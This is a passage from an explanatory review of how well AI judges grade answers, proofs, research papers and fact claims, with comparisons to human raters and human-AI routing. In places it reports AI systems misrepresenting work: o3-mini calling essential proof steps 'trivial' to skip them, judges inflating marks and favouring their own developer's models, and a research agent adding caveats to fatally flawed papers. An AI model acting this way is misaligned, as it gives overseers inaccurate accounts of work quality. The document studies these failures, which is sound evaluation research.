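Several studies report that AI judges are too lenient when they have no reference answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges tested in three languages tended to give credit for wrong answers. Adding the reference answer to the prompt reversed up to 85% of a judge's verdicts, though that was in the most extreme setting. A comparison with a sample of human verdicts suggests that the changes were mostly improvements. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings from 12 judges also bunched near the top of the scale, apparently because most answers look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

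*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study of programming feedback at the National University of Singapore, has the most lopsided results. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (sensitivity) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (specificity).

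Judges like this can hardly tell candidates apart. If one model's feedback is valid 90% of the time and another's 70%, a judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity passes 93.9% of the first model's feedback and 89.7% of the second's, which reduces a 20-point difference to about four points.

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of the project, describes three attempts to correct the totals. A majority vote of all 14 judges reduced the largest error in any model's estimated score only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Treating feedback as invalid if at least four judges rejected it reduced the largest error to 2.8%. A lower threshold helps because it catches more of the bad feedback. If each judge rejects a quarter of the bad feedback, and the judges err independently, at least eight will reject the same bad item only about 1% of the time, while at least four will do so 48% of the time.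 Four judges would almost never reject a valid item by accident. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual percentages will differ, and the best threshold on another task may not be four.

In the third method, people graded the feedback of a few models. The researchers used those grades to estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity, then used the estimates to correct its scores for other models. With five human-graded sets of feedback, the largest error was 1.2%. This is impressive given how poorly the judges grade individual items, though the human grading took about 200 hours. People had graded the feedback of only six models, so the evidence that the correction works for a new model is weak. The correction also fixes only the score, so it doesn't help a student who receives bad feedback that the judges passed.

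AI judges vary in how generous they are, however. On the solar-cell questions, Opus 5.5 without the computed answer failed 30.7% of the correct answers and passed only 11.1% of the wrong ones. In the Singapore study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity (53.5%) and the lowest sensitivity (83.8%). Stronger judges may be more likely to reject answers they can't confirm.

A judge's specificity also varies with the type of answer, so a figure measured on one type is a poor guide to another, even when the subject is the same. Opus 5.5 accepted between 6% and 11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched text, but 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database. The database answers stated computed results, and little in their wording showed that the query behind them was faulty.

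### When the judge has the answer key

When the judge has a reference answer, grading can be so narrow a task that almost any good model can do it. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 maths problems from South Korea's college entrance exam and used GPT-5 to mark the answers. GPT-5 had the official answer and only had to decide whether the tested model's final answer was equivalent. For example, it had to recognise that ½ and 0.5 are the same number, which a program that simply compares text would mark as different. A judge used this way doesn't check the reasoning, so a model that reaches the right number by a faulty argument passes.

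This works only if the judge uses the answer key, and older judges sometimes didn't. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against them. Half of the submitted answers matched the false reference, so random guessing would score 50%, while a judge that followed its instructions would still score close to 100%. On science questions with a randomly chosen false reference, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often marked answers wrong even though they matched the reference, because they contradicted what it had learned in training. The problem almost disappeared when the false reference was the answer the judge would have given.

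Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't stop judges from ignoring the key. This fits their results for model size, since larger versions of the same model were sometimes worse, but it doesn't fit their results for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% on the science questions, while the reasoning version fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Ignoring the key is probably a minor problem for the best current judges.

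An AI judge that always follows the reference answer will repeat any errors in it. Krumdick and colleagues observed a judge identify its reference answer as false, disregard it and grade the response correctly.

A correct reference can also mislead a judge when it isn't the only good answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and does harm when many are, as with summaries. The fire-safety judge seems to have had the same problem, since it failed correct answers for saying more than the terse official reply.

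### Does grading a question require solving it?

JudgeBench's premise is that a model can't reliably grade answers to a question it can't reliably answer itself. The results support only a weaker version of this premise.

The premise holds only for grading without a reference. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.81 on questions it had failed once it had a good answer to compare with. Badshah and Sajjad had already reported in *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) that models shown the reference could accurately judge other answers to questions they had answered wrongly.

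When judges have no reference answer, their ability to solve a question is strongly linked to their ability to grade answers to it, but the difficulty of the questions could explain part of this link. Hard questions may produce errors that are difficult to spot, even for a judge that knows the answer. Krumdick and colleagues partly check this by reporting separate results for the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, which leaves out the hardest ones. Among these, judges had a kappa of 0.56 on questions they had solved and 0.22 on questions they had failed. The judge's ability therefore seems to matter, although the questions that the weaker judges failed were probably still harder than the rest.

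A model that fails a question can sometimes still grade answers to it, though poorly. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had to pick the correct answer from a pair, their kappas on questions they had failed were 0.30 and 0.39, clearly better than guessing. Phi 4, a smaller model, scored −0.08, which is no better than guessing.

A judge may be able to grade some answers to problems it can't solve, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but anyone can check the factors 83 and 97 by multiplying them. A judge can also reject an answer without knowing the correct one if it finds a mistake in the method. Given the database queries behind the solar-cell answers, Opus 5.5 identified some that calculated a mean where the question asked for a median. With the queries, it passed 26.0% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 46.6% without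 them.

This kind of checking is more useful for rejecting wrong answers than for passing right ones. One flaw is enough to reject an answer, but finding none doesn't show that the answer is correct. The judge then has to guess, and cautious judges will fail many correct answers. Opus 5.5 still failed 24.2% of the database system's correct answers after it had been shown the queries. Some wrong answers also contain no visible flaw, such as a wrong number given without any working.

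A model that can solve a question can't necessarily grade it, either. GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly. In the Singapore study, a model's position on a public chatbot leaderboard was a poor predictor of how well it caught bad feedback.

Stronger judges do better on a fixed set of questions. On the solar-cell answers, without a reference, Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.56 and Qwen3-14B had 0.09. When a frontier model grades a much weaker one, there may be few questions that the judge can't answer, and the developer can then do without reference answers for many purposes.

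The difficulty returns when the candidate is a frontier model. Such models can only be told apart by questions that some of them fail, and any judge of similar ability will fail many of those questions too. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested how well judges find faulty steps in difficult reasoning. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73.7 and found only 62.5% of the errors. Both are far better judges than GPT-4o was in 2024, but the material they are judging is harder.

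So when a judge has no reference answer, greater ability seems mostly to move the problem to harder questions. It may not help at all with some questions. For example, a judge can't work out the median efficiency of several hundred devices by reasoning if it can't see the records.

A direct test would have current models answer and grade Krumdick and colleagues' 200 questions, then compare each model's kappa on the questions it gets wrong with GPT-4o's 0.16. The best models might get too few wrong to give a meaningful kappa, and researchers would then have to write harder questions, which takes about an hour per question.

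## Grading proofs, research and other long work

The finance and solar-cell questions had short answers, so a judge with the answer key only had to compare two results. But the value of a proof or a research paper lies in its argument, so the judge has to check that argument. How hard this is depends on the work's claims.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it, as with the factors of 8,051. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a few minutes by looking for repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. In both cases the check is short and mechanical, so a judge can grade an answer it could never have found.

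The advantage disappears for claims that something doesn't exist. Someone who says that a sudoku has no solution can't hand over a completed grid, so the checker has to follow an argument that rules out every possible grid, or repeat the search. Similarly, in research, other people can run a method that a paper claims will work, but they have nothing to run if the paper claims that no method works. A claim that nobody has tried an idea takes one sentence to write but may take days to check, because the checker has to find and read the papers that might contradict it.

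Long proofs are hard to check because one false step can invalidate the whole argument. If a judge wrongly objects to 1% of valid steps, it will pass a flawless 200-step proof only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). A more lenient judge would pass more flawless proofs but would also be more likely to miss the one false step in a bad proof.

It is tempting to skip the argument and check only the final answer. A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof competition for high-school students, shows what goes wrong. It asks for every positive whole number k such that

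(1/(n+1)) · Σ C(n,i)ᵏ, summed over i from 0 to n,

is a whole number for every positive whole number n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. With n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is whole only when k is even. A few more small cases suggest that every even k works, and this is the correct answer. Proving it for every n is the hard part, and someone who guessed from the small cases hasn't done it. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had experts grade 11 models on this competition. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem. The experts often saw models spot a pattern in small cases and assert, without proof, that it always holds.

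*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) points out that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 answered 65.6% of short-answer olympiad problems correctly but earned 20.0% of the marks on a set of hard proofs. The two sets contain different problems, so difficulty probably explains part of the gap.

### Olympiad proofs

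A program such as Lean can check a proof written in a formal language, but the proofs in these studies are in ordinary prose, so someone has to read them. Petrov and colleagues recruited four experts who had been on a national olympiad team or had reached the final stage of selection for one. Each model attempted the six problems four times, and two experts marked each solution.

The researchers then gave the same solutions to three AI judges, along with the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer. These are some of the average totals, out of 42:

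| Candidate | Experts | o4-mini as judge | o3-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| **o3-mini** | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |
| **o1-pro** | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 | 21.0 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)** | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| **QwQ** | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 | 18.8 |
| **Average of all 11 candidates** | 4.6 | 9.4 | 18.7 | 17.5 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the experts did. It gave its highest mark to QwQ, one of the weakest candidates, perhaps because QwQ's simpler write-ups were easier to follow. The best judge, o4-mini, still gave an average mark twice the experts'. It also favoured OpenAI's models, ranking itself first and placing o1-pro above DeepSeek-R1, even though the experts gave DeepSeek-R1 ten times as many points. The experts' marks aren't perfect either, because solutions from five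 models added late weren't fully anonymous. But o3-mini wasn't one of the five, so this can't explain the largest gap.

A verified solution helped surprisingly little here, even though a human-written reference had let GPT-4o grade answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. This is probably because a proof can't be graded just by comparing it with a reference. A valid proof may take a different route, and an invalid one may follow the same route but leave out an essential step. Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini, when its own proofs were being graded, often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". A judge has to notice that the step is missing and know that it isn't trivial.

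Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind got better results later that year. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines for each of 60 problems and had it mark 840 solutions by 14 models. The correlation between each model's average mark from Gemini and its average from human experts was 0.96 on the easier half of the problems and 0.93 on the harder half. Across 170 of the company's internal systems, the correlation on the harder half was 0.87.

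These correlations concern whole models, and the models differed greatly in performance. On the easier problems, the experts gave Claude Opus 4 about 12% of the marks and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think 84%. A fairly crude judge could put those two in the right order. Averaging also hides mistakes on individual proofs. If a judge's errors are random and typically two points on a seven-point proof, its average over 30 proofs will typically be off by less than 0.4 points. Averaging wouldn't have removed the errors of Petrov's judges, which nearly all went in the same direction.

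In a second test by Luong and colleagues, AI judges sort 1,000 individual human-graded solutions to the harder problems into four groups: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. The groups are roughly equal in size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The judge sees only the problem and the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the correlation of 0.93, was right 44.3% of the time, and the best judge, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. The researchers attribute the contrast with the earlier correlation to averaging and to the missing reference solutions, but they changed both at once, so the results don't show which matters more. They recommend that people verify individual grades, and they used human marks for their own main results.

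On the same test, a model that was much better at writing proofs was not clearly better at grading them. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think earned 65.7% of the marks on the harder problems, compared with 20.5% for o3. When the two models graded other solutions to those problems, Deep Think chose the right group 50.2% of the time, slightly less often than o3, though its mistakes were smaller on average. On the finance questions, by contrast, judges graded much better when they could solve the problem. Solving helps more there because a judge can compare a short answer with its own, while knowing one valid proof isn't enough to find the flaw in a different attempt.

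### Training a model to find the flaw

Those judges were general-purpose models. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to find faults in proofs without seeing a reference solution. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The model, which the researchers call a verifier, learned to list the faults in a proof and then score it. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematicians'. For example, if it gave 0.5 to a proof the mathematicians had scored 0, its reward was 0.5.

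Under this scheme, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets the full reward even if it invented the fault it reports. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether each fault exists and whether it justifies the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing faults lowered the reward.

The second check works because confirming a fault is easier than finding one. The verifier may have to examine every step to find a fault, but if it reports that step 14 divides by a number that could be zero, the meta-verifier can concentrate on step 14.

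After this training, the average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained just as accurate. The rise is weak evidence that the criticisms improved, because the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it. Better evidence comes from a later stage, when the researchers used one model to write and check proofs for 24 problems from three competitions. The model began with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times, so checking a proof took much more work than writing one. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds.

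Repeating a check helps when the model finds a flaw only some of the time. If one check finds the flaw 20% of the time and the checks err independently, the chance that all 64 miss it is less than one in a million. In practice the same model runs every check, so a flaw it can't recognise will get through all of them. Requiring a proof to pass every check can also reject correct proofs. If each check had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a fault, only about 4% of correct proofs would pass, so it is very important that the model doesn't invent faults.

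Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem. They judged 20 of the 24 problems fully solved, and those 20 proofs had passed all 64 checks. For the other four, the model had usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This suggests that a trained model can check olympiad proofs without a reference solution. But only those four problems tested whether it noticed that its best attempt was flawed, and olympiad problems are much shorter than most research mathematics.

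Newer general-purpose judges are surely better than the ones Petrov and colleagues tested in early 2025, but even Claude Opus 4.6 missed many of the errors in the *Reasoning Jury* test.

### PaperBench and its 8,316 items

A long piece of work that is too hard to judge as a whole can be split into parts. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) does this to grade AI agents' attempts to replicate machine-learning papers. An agent gets one of 20 papers and has to write all the code and rerun the experiments without seeing the original code. Grading one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours.

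For each paper, the OpenAI team and one of the original authors wrote a rubric structured as a tree. The root is the whole replication, and the branches below it are the paper's main contributions. They divided each contribution into smaller requirements until an expert who knows the paper could check a single item in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final items, each graded pass or fail. Some cover whether the code for an experiment appears correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the result matches the paper.

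The score is a weighted average, calculated from the bottom of the tree to the top. Suppose one contribution has three items: writing the code (weight 1), running it (weight 1) and matching the result (weight 2). If the agent wrote and ran the code but the result didn't match, the contribution scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 50%. If a second contribution scores 0 and the first has three times its weight, the replication scores 37.5%.

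The AI judge grades one item at a time. Its input is the paper, the rubric and the ten files from the agent's submission that look most relevant. To test it, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand and treated their verdicts as correct. With o3-mini as the judge, the F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. (F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of passed items that deserved to pass.) Grading with o3-mini cost about $66 per paper. The larger model o1 scored 0.84 and cost $830 per paper.

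Starace and colleagues call this judge a reasonable stand-in for a human, but less accurate than an expert. With hundreds of items per paper, many errors will cancel out, but not all of them when most items are failures. If 20% of the items deserve to pass and the judge gets 17% of each kind wrong, it will pass 83% of the good items and 17% of the bad ones, or about 30% of all items. This matters because the best agent in the main experiment scored only 21%.

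The judge also relied on work that is hard to reproduce. Each rubric took weeks to write with an author who already knew the research results. The researchers also reran every submission on a fresh machine because they considered it infeasible to verify code just by reading it. They offer a cheaper version of the test that skips this step and grades only the code, but o1's scores on it correlated only weakly (0.48) with its scores on the full test.

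### Research without an answer key

Nobody can write such a rubric for original research, because nobody knows the result in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model usage and additional computing power to write its own paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They were unusually well placed to judge it because they had spent months on the same question.

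The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The second paper was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. The agent had tried several signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could help, a negative claim that a checker can't test by running something. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

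AI reviewers had also read the drafts. One was a copy of the agent's model that saw only the finished document and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also use three outside reviewing tools. The copy never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it found many of the faults the experts later found. For instance, it objected that six failed signals don't prove that no signal works. However, it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones and mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers the experts rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts.

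So the AI reviewers could often identify what was wrong with a paper but not judge how much it mattered. They can already be used to list possible faults, but they are less useful for deciding whether to trust a paper, which depends on how serious the faults are. We can't tell how accurate they were because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have got both right.

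The human verdicts have weaknesses too. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Ordinary peer review avoids these problems but is very noisy. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the two papers in their study were bad enough for the verdict to be clear, which seems plausible given how closely the AI criticisms matched the human ones. A borderline paper would be a much harder test, and each review takes days of an expert's time.

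### Slipping known answers to the judge

Researchers can test whether a judge simply rejects everything by giving it work known to be good. The AI reviewers, for example, could have read the original authors' papers. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) included such checks in a test of legal writing. Models wrote full legal opinions on 81 German public-law cases from a university exam course. Three AI judges compared each opinion with a reference solution, which averaged about 7,000 words, and marked it from 0 to 100. The score was the median of the three marks.

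The researchers also submitted three planted answers for every case:

| Planted answer | Score | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| **The reference solution itself** | 100 | A judge that invents faults or never gives full marks |
| **The reference solution to a different case** | 0 | A judge that rewards length, legal style or citations regardless of content |
| **A restatement of the facts** | 0 | A judge that rewards text for being about the right case |

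These controls take little effort, need no human grading and rule out some embarrassing failures. The judge from the first section that passes everything without reading would fail two of them. But they are very easy to pass when the judge has the reference solution, and Zubaer and colleagues call the endpoints "the easy case". A program that gave 100 to an exact copy of the reference and 0 to everything else would get a perfect result but be useless for grading essays.

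The 32 models scored between 4.8 and 76.4, in the range that the controls don't test. Longer essays tended to score higher. The second control shows that length alone doesn't earn marks for an irrelevant essay, but not whether a relevant essay earns extra marks for being long.

As a partial check, the researchers used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to regrade 21 essays. It ranked them much as the three original judges had, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Its scores were close to theirs for the worst essays but fell further below them for better ones, rising only 5.6 points for every ten-point rise in the original scores. Its written comments suggest that the original judges had been too lenient about invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions, which are serious errors in a legal opinion. However, Opus 5 may have biases of its own, and no human has graded any of the essays.

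Harder controls could test the middle of the scale. A lawyer could take a reference solution and reverse one conclusion, or replace a real provision with an invented one, changing nothing else. A judge that still gave the solution full marks would have missed an error whose location and seriousness the lawyer already knew. The opposite control would be a correct solution that uses an unusual method, since Luong and colleagues found that their proof grader sometimes marked down such solutions.

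## People and AI judges measured against the truth, alone and together

An AI judge's error rate means little without the error rate of the people it would replace. Many of the comparisons so far use human verdicts as the standard, so they can't measure how often people are wrong. Some researchers have instead scored people and AI against the same known answers, and the people have usually done worse. Others have tested whether people and AI do better together than alone.

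### SAFE and the crowd workers

In "Long-form factuality in large language models" (2024), Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It checks a long answer one fact at a time. For example, if an answer contains the sentence "She won a Nobel Prize in 1903 and another in 1911", SAFE checks each prize separately.

1. A language model splits the sentence into two statements, one for each prize.
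2. It rewrites each statement to make sense by itself, so "she" becomes "Marie Curie".
3. It drops any statement that it doesn't consider worth checking.
4. It sends several queries about each remaining statement to Google.
5. It reads the search results and decides whether they support the statement.

The score for the whole answer depends on both the share and the number of supported statements, so a model can't score well by making one safe claim. Unlike a reference-free judge, SAFE looks for its own evidence.

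Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowd workers on about 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the two gave the same verdict 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. SAFE was also about 20 times cheaper.

SAFE and the crowd workers disagreed on 28% of the facts. If the sample of 100 is typical, SAFE was right and the crowd workers were wrong on about 21% of all facts, so the crowd workers were at most about 79% accurate. By the same reasoning, SAFE was at most about 93% accurate. Both accuracies could be much lower, because SAFE and the crowd workers may have made the same mistakes on facts where they agreed.

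The researchers called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI hype, objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not a professional fact-checker. He is right about the word, but if a company would otherwise have hired crowd workers, beating them is the relevant test, and their working conditions are part of the comparison. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a Guardian report about a woman who rated answers from Google's Gemini. Her time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. This is one worker's account, but AI judges often replace this kind of evaluator.

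Crowd workers also do better as a group. Nieman Lab (2020) reported on a study in which ten laypeople rated news stories after reading only the headlines and opening sentences. Their average rating agreed with professional fact-checkers' ratings as closely as the professionals' ratings agreed with each other. However, collecting ten opinions per fact would cancel much of the savings from using crowd workers, and news headlines are easier to assess than technical claims.

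Later studies found faults in most of SAFE's steps. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that SAFE's developers had validated it only on biographies, which consist largely of simple facts. On other texts it extracted statements such as "3.2 is a number", and it split one claim about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping ones, so a single mistake could count several times. Human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims to the one from Song and colleagues' method in only 26 of 360 comparisons. This result probably overstates the problem, because the researchers left out SAFE's third step to save time and money, and that step might have removed some of the pointless statements.

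SAFE can also change a claim before checking it. Annotators for *VeriFact* (2025) found that 12.68% of the facts SAFE extracted were incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. If "the drug is safe for adults without kidney disease" becomes "the drug is safe for adults", the search tests a claim that the candidate never made. The search can mislead too, because SAFE reads only the short snippets on Google's results page. In one case in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), repetitive snippets led SAFE to conclude that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

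### Experts miss errors too

Marcus's objection is a reason to compare AI with experts instead. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately experts check long research reports written by AI. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed research questions in an area where they had published, then checked claims from the resulting reports. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. The researchers had planted an error in four-fifths of these, and the rest were narrow claims they had confirmed from the cited source.

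The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden tests right, even though they chose the reports they felt most confident about and knew their full pay depended on passing such tests. If they accepted all the true claims, they caught about half of the planted errors. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%.

The experts did much better when they had an opposing case to assess. In the next stage, an AI checker that disagreed with the current verdict on a claim had to present its evidence, and the expert decided which side had the stronger case. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, the experts' accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 90.9%. Some of this gain may have come simply from looking at the claims again. But checking a specific objection is also easier than finding one, as with the meta-verifier for proofs.

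SAFE did badly on these reports, with accuracy 27.5 percentage points below that of Huang and colleagues' own AI checker, which reads whole documents. So SAFE is a poor guide to what automated fact-checkers can do now, and crowd workers are probably a poor guide to what experts can do with help.

### A critic for code reviewers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested a similar kind of help. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to record each one. They then trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to quote suspicious lines and explain what was wrong with them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the code without AI help. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code.

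Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries. Training on bugs of this kind helped CriticGPT, but the contractors who inserted the bugs had to check that an AI critic sometimes missed them, which made the test harder for the AI. Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself.

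CriticGPT's main weakness was that it reported imaginary bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also produced more false alarms.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. These contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's, though still more than those people wrote by themselves. The reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments but rarely added any.

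The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down "flawless" answers this severely only 6% of the time. Many of the original ratings were probably wrong, but the comparison is imperfect because the first group included only answers CriticGPT had flagged, and its critiques may have convinced some reviewers of problems that weren't real.

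An experiment with contest problems avoided this difficulty because software tests established which solutions worked. Contractors saw two solutions, one of which passed the tests, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running any code. An early critic model gave them no significant help on these hard problems, where human reviewers most need it. McAleese and colleagues suspect that they were too hard for the critic. The researchers had needed many ChatGPT attempts to get a working solution to each problem, while the critic wrote only one critique.

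### Sending the uncertain items to people

People and AI can also grade separately, with a rule for choosing whose verdict to use. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. High-quality human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, so the standard was still human judgment, though more careful than ordinary rating. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

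The AI was right 87.7% of the time. An individual crowd worker was right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five was right 80.6% of the time. But when the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the human majority was more accurate:

| | AI | Human majority |
|---|---|---|
| **280 sentences with low AI confidence** | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| **The other 1,638 sentences** | about 92% | about 82% |
| **All sentences** | 87.7% | 80.6% |

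Using the human verdict for the 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated, though other cut-offs were also more accurate than the AI alone.

A small example shows when such an arrangement can work. Suppose an AI and a person grade 100 answers:

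| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 60 | 20 |
| **AI wrong** | 10 | 10 |

The AI scores 80 and the person 70. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would score 90, because the person is right on ten of the 20 answers that the AI gets wrong. If the person had been wrong on all 20, consulting them could not have improved on the AI's score. The first requirement for beating the AI alone is therefore that the two make different mistakes.

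The second is to know when to trust the person, because a less accurate grader can improve the result only on a well-chosen set of answers. Suppose the person's verdict replaces the AI's on 30 answers chosen at random. On average, this will fix three of the AI's mistakes and introduce six new ones, lowering the score to 77. If the 30 are instead the answers the AI is least confident about, and its confidence is a good guide, they might include eight mistakes that the person can fix and only four correct verdicts that the person would overturn, which raises the score to 84.

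Two 2026 studies tried this on a wider range of tasks and gained almost nothing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about specialist knowledge, long texts and deceptive behaviour, so many of its tasks were not strictly grading. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of laypeople 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

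The people in that study were much further behind the AI than Jain and colleagues' raters had been, and they were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of all questions. GPT-5-mini's confidence also did little to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and passing only low-confidence questions to people would leave the AI's confident errors uncorrected.

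*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a larger potential gain from combining people and AI. Across 3,957 items, Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time and a panel of three people 62.5%. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so sending each item to whichever was right would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers had selected tasks that AI found difficult, which probably makes this gain larger than it would be in ordinary use.

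In practice, routing items between humans and AI achieved almost none of the potential gain. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test items, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Adding a person still offered more than adding another model. Sonnet and Gemini shared more mistakes with each other than either did with people. Perfect routing between the two models would have reached only 74.9% on the test items, compared with 78 to 79% for a model and people. This supports keeping people involved even when they are slightly less accurate, but someone still has to find a reliable way to choose between the verdicts.

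### When help becomes persuasion

Another way to improve the combination is to help people judge the items they receive more accurately. Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of AI help on the 280 low-confidence sentences. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. The only kind that significantly improved their accuracy, to 73.3%, was showing them the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted, but not its reasoning or verdict.

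Evidence worked because it helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy went from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than unaided raters. They followed the AI even when it was wrong, which researchers call over-reliance.

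Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when people assisted by evidence judged the low-confidence sentences. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because people from earlier rounds could return. In a later round, sending the low-confidence sentences to more experienced raters without help gave 90.3%. Evidence no longer helped those raters, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly worse.

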